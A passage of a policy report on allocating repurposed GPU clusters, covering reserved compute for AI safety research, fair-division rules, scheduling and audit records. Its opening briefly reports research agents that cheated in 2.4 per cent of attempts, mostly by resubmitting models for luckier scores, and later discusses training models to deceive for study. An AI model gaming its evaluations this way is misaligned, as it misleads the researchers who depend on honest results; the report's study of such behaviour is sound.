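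Demand for computing could grow quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion. At $4 an hour per agent, each run would cost about $8,000 in fees alone. A researcher who once tested two ideas a month can now have agents test hundreds, and may use up the available GPU-hours long before testing every idea.

The method works only where a test can measure the failure. Researchers still have to design the tests and watch for cheating, which the study found in 2.4 per cent of attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. More compute alone would not reveal a kind of deception that nobody had thought to test for.

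### Should safety research have a reserved share?

A reserved share is a part of a cluster that only one kind of project can use. Advocates of a share for safety research make three claims:

1. The market and existing programmes supply less safety research than society needs.
2. Lack of compute is one of the things holding it back.
3. Reserved compute would actually go to safety research.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that safety research is under-supplied because companies have little reason to pay for research whose benefits spread widely. This common argument for public funding also applies to much medical and climate research, so it doesn't show that safety should take priority over other sciences.

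Britain's 2026 call for time on Isambard-AI gave priority to medicine, fusion energy, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, but did not name AI safety. A study of why language models deceive people might qualify under scientific discovery, but it would compete with projects that fit the call far better. Reserving computing time for safety research can correct an omission like this, and so can adding safety to the list of priorities.

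Evidence that a lack of compute holds safety research back is mixed. The August study shows that many useful experiments cost little, and the 800 applications for British grants show demand for a package of money, advice and compute rather than compute alone. Some work also needs access that no public cluster can provide. In one part of the August study, agents produced training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Outsiders could not have repeated this without Anthropic's unreleased model, however many GPUs they had. The case that compute is the constraint is strongest for teams that want to use agents or study the internals of large open models, and already have the skills to do so.

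Whether reserved compute reaches safety research depends on how the steward defines the reserve. If the "safety research" label brings shorter queues, people will attach it to their existing projects. A team making a chatbot more accurate could truthfully call its work "reliability research". Requiring each project to name the danger it studies, and how its result could reduce that danger, would stop the most superficial relabelling. It would also take reviewers' time, and some borderline projects would still get through.

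Britain avoids part of the labelling problem by reserving compute for an institution. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees the AI Security Institute dedicated time on the AI Research Resource for testing models and analysing their risks. The institute decides how to use that time. This arrangement is easy to administer because everyone knows who belongs to the institute, but it doesn't help university researchers unless the institute chooses to share. The roadmap also doesn't say what percentage of the resource is reserved, so outsiders can't judge how much the guarantee reduces other users' access.

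That leaves less computing time for other users, such as cancer researchers. Demand for the same British machines already far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours, about 40 per cent more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Some of those requests may be inflated, but even half that total would use most of the machine's capacity for a year.

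A small reserve for safety research would still achieve a lot on a large second-hand cluster. Five per cent of the 5,000 donated A100s in the earlier example is 250 GPUs, almost as many as CAIS had when it started. Other users would keep 95 per cent of the machine and could borrow idle reserved GPUs if they accepted interruptions. On present evidence, a reserve of that size is defensible for a trial of a year or two, but there is no good case yet for reserving a third or a half of the machine.

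Safety research can also make AI more capable, which is the most awkward objection to giving it special treatment. A method that stops a model from inventing facts also makes the model more useful, and a company may then deploy it more widely. CAIS excludes projects whose safety benefit comes only from greater capability, but many projects improve both safety and capability. The August study's automatic check rejected methods that made a model less capable but would have accepted one that made it much more capable. A steward could use the same tests to check for gains in capability as well as losses, and ask a person to review any large gain.

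### Training a more capable model to study its deception

Suppose a team wants to find out whether models become more deceptive as they get better at planning. It proposes to train an open model on long planning problems and test it for lying at each stage.

Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model that they deliberately give a dangerous trait, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Anthropic includes such models among its fellowship's safety topics. The project would clearly be eligible if the team only wanted to make an existing model lie and then look for signs of lying in its internal values. But the team would also improve the model's planning, and CAIS's ban on work that improves general capabilities appears to cover that.

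The steward should first ask whether the team could compare existing weaker and stronger open models. If so, the team doesn't need to train a new one. The team might reply that those models differ in many other ways, so a comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of planning. That is a good scientific reason to train a series of models from the same starting point.

The steward could then approve the project on condition that the final model stays weaker than the best open models on standard tests of planning and reasoning. Anyone could already download a better planner, so the project would add little danger. The team would need a further review to exceed that limit, and another before releasing a model that had learned to deceive. A team that wants to build a better planner than any open model should apply for ordinary research time, where reviewers would have to weigh the new capability openly.

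The hardware also limits the risk. At the efficiency assumed for the eBay cluster, 250 A100s would need more than six years to train another Apertus. A reserve of that size can fine-tune large models and train small ones, but it can't secretly produce a frontier model.

### Three hundred students at ten o'clock

Suppose a university wants 300 students to experiment with a small language model in the same hour each week for 12 weeks. If each student had a whole GPU, the course would use 3,600 GPU-hours, about a third of the imaginary college's award. That total is modest, but few universities have 300 GPUs free at once.

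The students can share GPUs, because an operator can divide an A100 into as many as seven separate parts. On the 80-gigabyte version, each part gets about 10 gigabytes, enough to run a 2-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 4 gigabytes. Six servers with eight GPUs each would provide 336 places, leaving some spare in case a GPU fails. The whole course would need 576 GPU-hours.

The waiting jobs are a harder problem. A cluster with CAIS's 48-hour limit might have to block new long jobs on those six servers for the two days before each class. If every job lasted 48 hours and nothing shorter could fill the gap, each GPU would sit idle for an average of 24 hours before class. That would waste 1,152 GPU-hours a week to provide 48. Short experiments, such as the half-hour training runs in the August study, could use most of that time, so a cluster serving both teaching and safety research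 would waste less than one serving only teaching.

The university could also rent GPUs for the class. The UK government plans to use cloud companies for short peaks in demand like this, alongside its own supercomputers. At October's price, 48 H100s for 12 one-hour classes would cost about $1,600. But it would be hard to find a company that will promise them for the same hour every week in a year when customers have booked most new capacity. A steward with old A100s could promise that hour at the start of term, and should have a second class time ready in case the cluster fails.

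## Fair allocation: principles and the procedures that apply them

Requests for free computing time usually exceed the supply, so a steward has to refuse some applicants or give them less than they asked for. The first half of premise 5 is that the steward can do this fairly. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) uses the philosopher John Broome's definition of a fair division as one that satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. Laws and contracts settle the strength of some claims in advance. The organisation that runs the machine has to judge the rest by its own values.

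### Five rival principles

| Principle | Who has the strongest claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | The applicant with the best proposal or record | Past computing time may have helped to build the record |
| Need | The applicant with no other way to do the work | Applicants have a reason to hide their other resources |
| Equal shares | Nobody, because every applicant gets the same amount | Projects differ in size |
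| Expected social benefit | The project likely to do the most good for everyone | Reviewers have to guess how research will turn out |
| Reward for contribution | Whoever supplied money, machines or work | Rich institutions can contribute more |

Merit and need often favour different applicants. A famous laboratory may write the best proposal but already own a cluster, while a college with a weaker proposal has none. Lane and colleagues warn that awards based only on scientific merit may go mostly to people who already have the most knowledge, experience and resources. Merit can also conflict with social benefit, since a brilliant result may matter only to specialists while a routine safety test could protect millions. Rewarding contribution conflicts most directly with meeting need, because need is usually lowest at the institutions that can contribute the most.

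American policy has moved towards fair access. The charter of XSEDE, which allocated time on US research computers until 2022, set the goal of maximizing the machines' scientific impact. Its successor, ACCESS, promises fair access for researchers whatever the size of their institution, although it still reviews large requests on their merits.

### Dividing 1,000 GPU-months

A GPU-month is one GPU reserved for a month, or about 730 GPU-hours. A steward might have 1,000 GPU-months to award and receive requests for 1,400: 800 from a top-ranked laboratory, 400 from a safety nonprofit, and 20 from each of ten colleges.

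Under strict ranking, the steward fills requests in order of merit until nothing is left. The laboratory gets 800, the nonprofit gets the remaining 200, and the colleges get nothing.

Under proportional cuts, the steward multiplies every request by the same fraction:

1,000 / 1,400 ≈ 0.714

The laboratory gets 571, the nonprofit 286 and each college 14. This seemingly neutral division would satisfy Broome's definition if a larger request were always a stronger claim, but the size of a request only shows how much computing the applicant wants.

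Max-min fairness makes the smallest award as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than they requested. The steward can work it out in three steps:

1. Divide the pool equally among the 12 applicants, which gives about 83 each.
2. Give the colleges the 20 each that they asked for, since that is less than 83. This uses 200.
3. Divide the remaining 800 equally between the laboratory and the nonprofit, which gives them 400 each.

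In spring 2026, Sweden's national computing organisation, NAISS, adopted the simpler rule of capping requests, to encourage its largest users to apply to EuroHPC. In the example, a cap of 400 would reduce total requests to exactly 1,000 and produce the same division as max-min fairness. A cap is easier to justify where the laboratory can apply for time on a larger machine elsewhere.

The steward can also combine principles. Giving the laboratory twice the weight of other applicants would recognise its merit without excluding the colleges. If the laboratory's university paid half the running costs, the university might instead claim 500 GPU-months and let the laboratory compete for part of the rest. EuroHPC and its partners also split computing time according to their contributions, including on the quantum computer that Lane and colleagues studied.

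| Rule | Laboratory | Nonprofit | Each college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Proportional cuts | 571 | 286 | 14 |
| Max-min fairness | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Max-min with double weight for the laboratory | 533 | 267 | 20 |
| Half the pool for the laboratory's university, max-min for the rest | 650 | 150 | 20 |
| Lottery for whole requests | 800 or 0 | 0 or 400 | 20 |

All of these rules except the last can produce an award too small to use. If the nonprofit's experiment needs all 400 GPU-months, strict ranking wastes the 200 it gives the nonprofit, which could have met every college's request. If every project needs its full request to be useful, the steward can fund the colleges and either the laboratory or the nonprofit, but not both large projects.

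### Drawing lots

Allocators can use a lottery to choose between applicants whose claims are about equally strong. Broome thought lotteries could be fair when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to award some exploratory research grants, after assessors have checked which proposals qualify.

Suppose all 12 applicants qualify and the steward draws their names in random order, giving each its full request if enough time remains. The colleges always get their 20 GPU-months, because their requests fit alongside either large project. The laboratory and the nonprofit each have an even chance of getting their full request. If the nonprofit is drawn before the laboratory, 400 GPU-months are left over, which the steward could offer to the laboratory for a smaller project.

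Lotteries are most useful when there are many small applicants. If 100 colleges each wanted 20 GPU-months from a pool of 200, proportional cuts would give each of them 2, or 1,460 GPU-hours. That is less than one training run of the billion-parameter Pythia-1B takes on A100s, even with the best settings. A lottery would give ten colleges their full request, enough for a real project, and the others would lose little more than the time spent on a short application. It also prevents reviewers from favouring people they know. But a lottery ignores differences in quality, even when one proposal is clearly better than the others.

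### Who gains by exaggerating

Proportional cuts reward applicants who ask for too much. If the laboratory doubles its request to 1,600, its award rises from 571 to 727, while the nonprofit's falls to 182 and each college's to 9. The others then have a reason to inflate their own requests.

Max-min fairness removes this incentive for the laboratory, which would still get 400. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides from the University of California, Berkeley, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, lists two attractions of the rule: every user can get at least an equal share, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need.

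The second property assumes that hours people don't need are worthless to them, and it doesn't stop them from wasting time that others could use. If one college asks for 100 GPU-months and uses only 20, the laboratory and the nonprofit each lose 40. If all ten colleges ask for 100, each of the 12 applicants gets 83, and the two large projects lose almost four-fifths of their time.

People can exaggerate how much computing they need without meaning to cheat. Jetstream2, an American research cloud, advises teachers to greatly overestimate what their classes will use, because students leave machines running.

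Applicants can also gain by splitting up. If the laboratory applied as four groups that each wanted 200 GPU-months, max-min fairness would give each group and the nonprofit 160, so the laboratory would receive 640. ACCESS tells close collaborators to submit one request together. It also generally lets a researcher have a separate project for each research grant, but only one project for all work not supported by a reviewed grant. These rules reduce artificial splitting, but they give well-funded researchers more chances to get computing time.

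### Peer review and tiered applications

Most large awards depend on peer review. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, describe how it works at two British national facilities:

1. The facility opens a call for proposals.
2. A technical team checks whether the requested hardware suits the work.
3. A committee decides which projects get time.
4. The facility sends out decision letters months later.

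DiRAC, one of the facilities, serves physicists and astronomers and assesses about 67 applications a round. It judges the science and the case for computing separately, so an otherwise good project can fail on either. This guards against wasteful requests, but it favours teams with an expert to write the case for computing.

ACCESS uses a tiered system, in which the paperwork grows with the request. It awards its three smaller tiers in credits, each worth roughly an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. ACCESS's *Project Types* gives the limits:

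| Tier | Limit | Application | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | A short summary | Check that the applicant and machine are suitable |
| Discover | 1.5 million credits | One page | The same check |
| Accelerate | 3 million credits | Up to three pages | Merit review by a panel |
| Maximize | No general limit | Up to ten pages | Merit review by a panel, twice a year |

ACCESS typically decides on requests in the first three tiers within two weeks. It issues half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of at most three pages. Graduate students can lead projects in the two lowest tiers, so a student at a small college can start without a professor's grant.

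For Maximize requests, the panel recommends an amount without considering how much time is available. If the recommendations exceed the available time, staff apply a formula that reduces large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants. This separates scientific judgement from rationing. In the example, a panel might endorse all 1,400 GPU-months, and most of the cuts would then come from the laboratory's award. Applicants have four weeks to appeal, but when the formula has reduced awards, an appeal may have to wait for the panel's next meeting.

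IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre, has tried to save reviewers' time in another way. Its *Computing time allocation rules* exempt the smallest requests from peer review, up to a combined 10 per cent of the capacity requested. These requests get only a technical check and the average score of the reviewed projects. In the example, 10 per cent of the 1,400 GPU-months requested is 140, so seven colleges would skip review while three with identical requests would not. A fixed threshold, like those in ACCESS, avoids this by treating identical requests the same way.

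Some institutions give unsuccessful applicants a second chance. The University of Southern Denmark allocates its own share of time on LUMI, a European supercomputer. Applicants for large projects must also enter the national competition. If they win time there, the university withdraws their local application, which leaves its share for researchers who would otherwise have missed out.

### Portable credits and exchange rates

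Credits let a programme approve a project before the researcher chooses a machine. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* shows how many hours a given number of credits converts to on each machine. Credits do not guarantee computing time, because the machine's operator can approve, change or refuse the researcher's exchange request. The operator may refuse it because the work is unsuitable or the machine is too busy.

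Exchange rates determine how attractive second-hand GPUs are. If a programme charges 100 credits for an hour on an H100 and 40 for an hour on an A100, in line with their relative training speeds, a student with 4,000 credits could buy 40 H100-hours or 100 A100-hours and do the same amount of training. But an A100 moves data from its memory about 60 per cent as fast as an H100, so for a job limited by memory speed, 100 A100-hours would do the work of about 60 H100-hours. A researcher with such a job would have good reason to choose the older chips, because the same credits would buy only 40 hours on an H100.

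No single rate is right for every job. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend basing rates on tests with real research programs, as the computing network for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, does. Canada measures its GPUs in a common "reference GPU unit" and had 19,475 unit-years to allocate in its 2025–26 competition (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

According to ACCESS's *Use credits*, operators can change their exchange rates. A steward with idle A100s could charge fewer credits for them until researchers started using them. Users can't transfer credits from one project to another, so the laboratory couldn't buy the colleges' hours. Trading would give more time to people ready to use it, but it would also undo any attempt to help colleges that are still learning.

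Credits can expire to prevent hoarding, as DiRAC's do every quarter. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes a less abrupt rule at a US Department of Energy computing centre, where projects that fall behind in using their time during the first three quarters lose part of it to projects that are running short. A steward could exempt users' first projects from early cuts, because inexperienced users are slow to start.

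### The queue and fair-share priority

An award sets how much time a project may use, but the scheduler decides whose job runs next. A scheduler is the program that manages a cluster's queue. Slurm, a widely used one, gives each waiting job a priority score:

priority = w₁ × waiting time + w₂ × fair-share + w₃ × service level + w₄ × job size + …

Administrators choose the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. The fair-share term falls as a user's recent use rises, and older use gradually counts for less. In the classic version, it is:

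fair-share = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the share of the machine promised to the user, and U is the user's share of recent use. Under the max-min division, the laboratory and the nonprofit each have 40 per cent of the pool. If the laboratory has accounted for 80 per cent of recent use and the nonprofit for the other 20 per cent, the laboratory's fair-share value is 2^(−2), or 0.25, and the nonprofit's is about 0.71. A college that has run nothing has a value of 1, so with all else equal its job goes first.

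The scheduler also fills gaps with small jobs that won't delay the job at the front of the queue. Fair-share priority doesn't hold GPUs idle for absent users, but a college that never submits a job gains nothing from its high priority.

### Dominant resource fairness

Counting GPUs alone can be unfair when users need different mixes of resources. A team that studies the internals of a large model may fill a server's memory while using few of its chips, so nobody else can use the rest. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) extends max-min fairness to such cases. A user's dominant resource is the one they take the largest fraction of, and the rule equalises those fractions across users.

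In the slides' example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs a tasks and B runs b, equal dominant shares and full use of the processors require:

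2a/9 = b/3  
a + 3b = 9

The solution is a = 3 and b = 2. User A gets 12 of the 18 gigabytes and user B gets 6 of the 9 processors, so each has two-thirds of the resource that matters most to them. Each could run fewer tasks with half the cluster to themselves. In practice, the scheduler repeatedly starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

Ghodsi and colleagues compare this rule with a market in which users start with equal shares and trade. In the same example, user B could raise its share of the processors in the market from 55 to 60 per cent by falsely claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task. Under dominant resource fairness, users can't gain by lying about their needs.

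The proof of that result assumes linear utility, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much, according to later lecture slides from UC Berkeley. This assumption fails for a training job that needs 64 linked GPUs and gets no value from 32. The rule is also hard to apply when some jobs can run only on certain servers, because the dominant resource may differ between groups of servers. A second-hand cluster built from several generations of GPU would have this problem, and its steward might do better to divide each generation separately.

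### What FAIR-Compute found about British allocation

The FAIR-Compute project, led from Queen Mary University of London, reported its results in July 2026. Between February and June, Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven British organisations, including the research funder UKRI, DiRAC, the government department responsible for public AI computing and the national supercomputing centre in Edinburgh. The researchers treated a claim as reliable only if organisations with different interests made it independently.

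They also received ten responses to a 16-question survey. Six came from people who run or support research computers, and four from funders, policy bodies and institutions, so the survey provides little evidence of how researchers see allocation. Respondents had no shared definition of fairness. They mentioned merit, shares in proportion to funding, equal access and national priorities. Need isn't on that list, although equal access comes close to it.

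The study found that manual peer review, rather than hardware, limits how far allocation can grow. Operators said a review could take about 60 to 100 person-hours. Staff shortages can worsen this bottleneck. In a notice reproduced in University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*, NSF described a backlog of unreviewed proposals and a much smaller workforce in December 2025.

The finding is plausible for the number of applications a programme can handle, but it doesn't mean Britain has enough GPUs, since start-ups alone have requested more time than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. If a machine is full, faster review changes who gets time and how soon, but it doesn't add GPU-hours. Repurposed hardware does add them, but it also brings more applications, so a steward that takes in a cluster without hiring reviewers could leave it partly idle while researchers wait for a decision.

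### A model of users who overstate their needs

FAIR-Compute's mathematical model concerns the running time that a user reserves for each job. Many schedulers stop a job when its reserved time runs out, and users rarely know exactly how long a job will take. Reserving extra time is therefore a form of insurance. Its cost is a longer wait, because the scheduler has more trouble finding room for a long job. The expected value of a job to its user is:

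expected value = E[V − κW − h]

V is the value of the finished result, κ is the loss from each hour in the queue, W is the waiting time, and h is any penalty for a bad estimate. E is the average over the job's possible outcomes.

A user has a job with an 80% chance of taking 10 hours and a 20% chance of taking 20. The result is worth 100 points if the job finishes within the reserved time, and each hour of waiting subtracts 1 point. If the user reserves 10 hours and waits 5, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. If they reserve 20 hours and wait 15, it is 100 − 15 = 85. The user does better to reserve 20 hours, even though the job will usually need only 10.

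A penalty of more than 1.25 points per unused hour makes reserving 10 hours better for the user than reserving 20, which leaves an average of 8 hours unused. But one job in five then fails, including jobs from honest users who couldn't have known they would need more than 10 hours. Zachariadis and colleagues also model a gentler rule, under which the scheduler interrupts an overlong job and returns it to the queue. They recommend a grace period for new users.

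### Four simulations and their limits

The researchers asked British facilities for job records with users' names removed, but none could release them on workable terms in time. They instead used a public dataset from American universities, mainly a year of records from Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University. Anvil wasn't busy enough to test the rules properly. With its real workload, about a quarter of the simulated machine was in use, and average waits were between 2 and 5 minutes under every rule, so the main experiments used artificial workloads with similar jobs but much more competition for the machine.

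| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority weights | Different settings for waiting time, fair-share, job size and service level | The setting with the highest utilisation, 87.4 per cent, had an average slowdown of 13.3. Another cut this to 8.2, with utilisation of 86.5 per cent |
| Simple rules | First come, first served; a rule based on job size; a plan made with full knowledge of every job | Average waits of 113, 81 and 84 minutes |
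| Private information | Shorter running times for a fifth of jobs; deadlines for 500 jobs | Average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes in the first test. In the second, ordinary rules finished about 340 jobs on time, and a plan with full knowledge finished all 500 |
| Sharing between two machines | One busy machine and one quiet one, with and without transfers | Average wait fell from 128 to 4 minutes with free movement, or to 9 with limits that protected the receiving machine |

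Slowdown is the time from submitting a job to finishing it, divided by its running time. A short job that waits for hours has a very high slowdown, which makes the measure useful for students and others with small experiments.

The first experiment supports treating the weights as policy. Utilisation rose by less than one percentage point while slowdown rose by 63 per cent, and a technician could make that trade-off without telling anyone. The second experiment suggests that a steward doesn't need special software, since a simple rule performed almost as well as planning with full knowledge. The rule's average wait was slightly shorter because the plan was optimised for a different measure.

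In the deadline test, ordinary rules had about half the average wait of the full-knowledge plan and higher utilisation, but they preserved only about two-thirds of the scientific value. Judging a cluster by its wait times can therefore be misleading. The researchers assigned the scientific value themselves, whereas users on a real cluster would have to state the value of their own jobs and would have a reason to exaggerate it.

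Letting jobs move freely between machines usually gave the shortest average wait. But in one test with two busy machines, only one of which had GPUs, jobs waited an average of 1.3 minutes with free movement and 1.0 minutes under a rule that moved a job only for a clear benefit. The simulations didn't measure harm to the receiving machine's own users, so they don't show whether sharing a college's cluster would make its students wait longer.

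A simulation built on American job records can't show how British researchers would behave. The records cover only people who already had access, so they leave out rejected applicants and people who never applied, the groups that matter most for fairness. Anvil also consists mainly of ordinary processors, while AI work needs GPUs. Each contention result comes from only one simulated period, and the simulated users didn't change their requests when the rules changed. The model of overstated running times is untested. The results are stronger evidence that queue settings matter than they are for any particular settings on a GPU cluster.

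### Snellius and Britain's AI Research Resource

Different users get time on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, under different principles. SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, runs the machine. Lane and colleagues describe four ways to get time on it: a grant, a contract between SURF and the researcher's institution, a European programme, and investment in the machine.

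According to VU Amsterdam's *Costs and Getting Access*, the university's contract lets all its researchers and master's students request computing time. The university recommends starting with 50,000 billing units, and projects that need more than about a million require a grant from the national research council. Utrecht University describes a small, non-competitive grant of up to 5,000 GPU-hours a year per project on SURF's research cloud. That is nearly seven GPU-months, about a third of what each college in the example wants.

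Britain's AI Research Resource divides its computing time more by purpose than Snellius does, with separate routes for small projects, priority fields, start-ups and the AI Security Institute. Ministers' view of social benefit therefore has more influence on who gets time in Britain. On Snellius, large grants depend on review, and some access depends on what an institution has paid. The British system can direct time to a new problem quickly, but this leaves less for good projects outside the priority fields.

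Both systems let small projects start without the full process required for large ones. A steward of repurposed hardware should do the same, as it takes little effort. A national AI programme can also review larger requests fairly quickly. The NAIRR pilot generally decided on them within a month, according to Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations*.

Another question of fairness is whether to sell computing time to paying customers. EuroHPC lets commercial users take up to a fifth of its share of the SURF quantum computer. At a workshop on that machine, many participants accepted paid use to the extent that the money improved the service for everyone else, although some wanted to earn as much as possible. If the pool in the example consisted of A100s, selling 100 GPU-months at 40 per cent of October's H100 price would raise about $80,000. That would pay for roughly a half-time engineer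 for a year, who might help the colleges more than the computing time would.

### Whether the hardware's history creates claims

A new public supercomputer belongs to the taxpayers who paid for it, but donors, people who lived nearby and people who lost money through an owner's crime can have claims on a repurposed one.

Donors have the weakest claim to decide who gets time, because a gift with chosen recipients is partly a private deal. If the donor of the 1,000 GPU-months wants 100 for a favoured partner, the steward should record a gift of 900 and allocate only those. Under max-min fairness, the colleges would still get 20 each, and the two large applicants would get 350 each. The donor deserves public credit for 900 GPU-months, and any tax relief should be based on the same figure.

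Communities near a data centre may have put up with noise, air pollution and strain on the electricity grid, and these burdens continue if a public body runs the machines on the same site. Computing time is poor compensation for most residents, who would gain more from cleaner generators or lower bills. Reserving a share of it for local colleges can still be fair, especially if the region helped to pay for the site, as Wyoming did for the centre that housed the Cheyenne supercomputer. If the machines are moved elsewhere, the burdens end for the original community, and any compensation owed for past harm is better paid in money.

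Victims who lost money because of an offence should come before researchers. American law allows the Attorney General to restore forfeited property to victims. If a GPU rental company defrauded its investors, giving its chips to universities would make those investors pay for the research. The government should sell the chips and repay the investors first. Smuggling cases such as Operation Gatekeeper are different because the offence is against national security policy, and there may be no individual with a loss to recover.

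Researchers in poorer countries often have the greatest need, but most national programmes put their own residents first. ACCESS requires a US-based project leader who plays a real part in the work. Foreign collaborators can join, subject to security restrictions that ACCESS tightened after a July 2025 notice from the NSF. Taxpayers can reasonably expect some priority on machines they bought. That argument is weaker for a privately donated machine, although taxpayers may still be paying for its electricity. Giving researchers in poorer countries remote access would also avoid the power shortages and missing parts that left many donated racks in Africa unused.

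A machine's age may matter more for fair allocation than its origin. Participants in the SURF workshop suggested giving the newest equipment to leading research and opening older equipment to wider use. The top-ranked laboratory can probably get time on a newer machine, while the colleges may have no alternative, so need should count for more in allocating time on second-hand GPUs than on a national flagship. This could leave small institutions with old machines permanently. Portable credits reduce that risk, because a college that outgrows the A100s can spend its credits on a faster machine.

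### A procedure for the 1,000 GPU-months

A steward can satisfy several of these principles by asking each large applicant for two figures: the amount it wants and the smallest amount with which it could finish a useful project. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Staff check that every applicant is eligible and has people able to run the jobs.
2. The steward sets aside 50 GPU-months for remote use by researchers in poorer countries, leaving 950.
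3. Each college gets its 20 without competing, half now and half after a short report. That leaves 750.
4. Reviewers decide whether the two large projects are good enough to fund and whether their minimum figures are credible.
5. If both minimums fit, both projects get them, and max-min fairness divides anything left over. If they don't fit, the better project goes first. If reviewers can't separate the two, the steward draws lots.
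6. The steward takes back time that nobody is using and offers it to projects that are running short.

If the laboratory could train a smaller model with 500 GPU-months and the nonprofit could answer its main question with 250, both would fit exactly. An applicant that exaggerates its minimum risks getting nothing, and one that understates it may get an award too small to use. Honesty is therefore safer for most applicants, although lying is still possible.

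The first half of premise 5 therefore holds in a limited sense. A steward can publish its rule before applications open, apply it to everyone and explain each decision, but it can't satisfy all five principles at once. The laboratory could fairly object that its better proposal got 300 GPU-months less than it asked for. The steward would answer that a strict ranking would have given the ten colleges nothing, and that the laboratory can apply for the rest on a newer machine.

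## Accountability: records, audits and consequences

Someone has to find out how researchers use their awards. The second half of premise 5 is that a steward can do this and act on what it learns.

Accountability means that someone must explain their conduct to someone else who can respond. Any accountability arrangement must specify who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequence. A researcher might answer to the steward for running the approved project, and lose the rest of the award for running something else. The steward might answer to its funder for keeping the machines in use, and lose the machines if they sit idle.

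A steward that posts every award online is transparent, but it is accountable only if a funder, a court or an auditor can demand reasons and act on them. Accountability can also work without much publicity. For example, an inspector could check a hospital's project in confidence and stop it if the hospital had broken the project's terms.

### A record for each stage

| Stage | Record | What it settles |
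|---|---|---|
| Origin and title | Previous owner, serial numbers, and lenders' releases or the court's final order | Whether the steward may keep the machines |
| Valuation | Resale value on the day of transfer, with its source | What the donor gave up |
| Transfer terms | Permitted uses, start date, who pays, and when the machines go back | What the recipient promised |
| Awards and refusals | Each request, the decision, the reason and the reviewers' interests | Whether the steward followed its own rules |
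| Use | GPU-hours reserved and GPU-hours of useful work, by project | Whether the award did anything |
| Results | Papers, models, courses and negative findings | What the public received |
| Disposal | Buyer or recycler, price, and proof of data erasure | Where the hardware and data ended up |

In the United States, record-keeping for surplus federal property can fail before disposal begins. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five agencies in *Federal Personal Property* (2018) and found that they generally had no policies for identifying property they no longer needed. A retired machine could therefore sit in a storeroom without reaching the disposal process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Personal Property Disposal*, some agencies don't regularly survey their inventories. Each agency has also set its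 own value threshold and doesn't track items below it.

The GSA, which runs the federal disposal process, has had trouble keeping track of property in its own storerooms. Government Executive (2024) reports that the GSA's inspector general spent four years auditing its programme for gifts from foreign governments and found some gifts missing and inventory tags lying on the floor.

Valuation records can mislead even when they are accurate. Between 2007 and 2013 a Californian, Steven Bolden, obtained 19,442 items from a federal programme that gives surplus computers to schools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man who Fraudulently Obtained and Sold Computers Destined for Schools* gives their original price as $30.3 million and their market value as $7.2 million. Federal agencies usually report donated property at its original price. If a steward had donated the Cheyenne supercomputer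 and reported its value this way, the figure would have been more than sixty times the machine's auction price.

Few programmes publish a full set of these records. The GSA publishes an annual list of property that agencies have given to outside recipients, with the recipient, the legal authority and the original cost. GAO's *Federal Property* (2019) found the underlying data unreliable because agencies had named the wrong legal authorities and left out some property. Most of the AI access programmes Lavinda examined reported nothing about use or results.

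Britain's national supercomputing service publishes better records of use. For the first quarter of 2026, ARCHER2 (2026) lists how many jobs each project ran, how much time it used and how much it was expected to use. One project, e786, ran 310 jobs and used about 11 per cent of its expected time. This doesn't prove waste, because the expected figure assumes that projects use their awards evenly, and e786 may have been saving its time for a large run. The list's "utilisation" column appears to show each project's share of the machine's time, whether or not the processors did useful work in that time.

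### What auditors found when they followed donated equipment

For its 2019 report, GAO looked at three federal departments that give equipment to colleges, state agencies and other outside bodies. All three had rules on how recipients should use the equipment but generally didn't know whether recipients followed them.

The closest parallel to repurposed computing is the Department of Energy's Laboratory Equipment Donation Program, which supplies colleges with used research equipment. Recipients must report on their use of the equipment after a year. Three recipients told auditors that they had never sent a report and that the department had never asked for one. Another had put several items in storage because they arrived in poor condition. Officials said contacting recipients manually had been unsustainable, and in 2019 they set up automatic reminders.

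Another of the department's programmes gave property to communities affected by cuts at its sites. The office responsible had stopped monitoring it because officials wrongly believed that its legal authority had expired. Between 2013 and 2017 the department reported using the programme to give away property that had originally cost more than $154 million. The officials who were supposed to monitor it didn't know which sites had reported those figures.

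Checks led to consequences at the Department of Agriculture. After an unannounced visit revealed that a school had sold equipment before using it for the required year, the department put the school on probation and made it send regular inventories. The department also expelled a college that couldn't say whether or how it was using its equipment. But officials relied on informal spot checks because they had little money for travel or staff.

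GAO warns that its findings don't represent the whole government, and because of the missing reports, nobody knows how common the abuses were. The rules already required most of the right information, so a steward that copies those rules without paying anyone to read the reports would probably do no better.

### Reserved time and useful time

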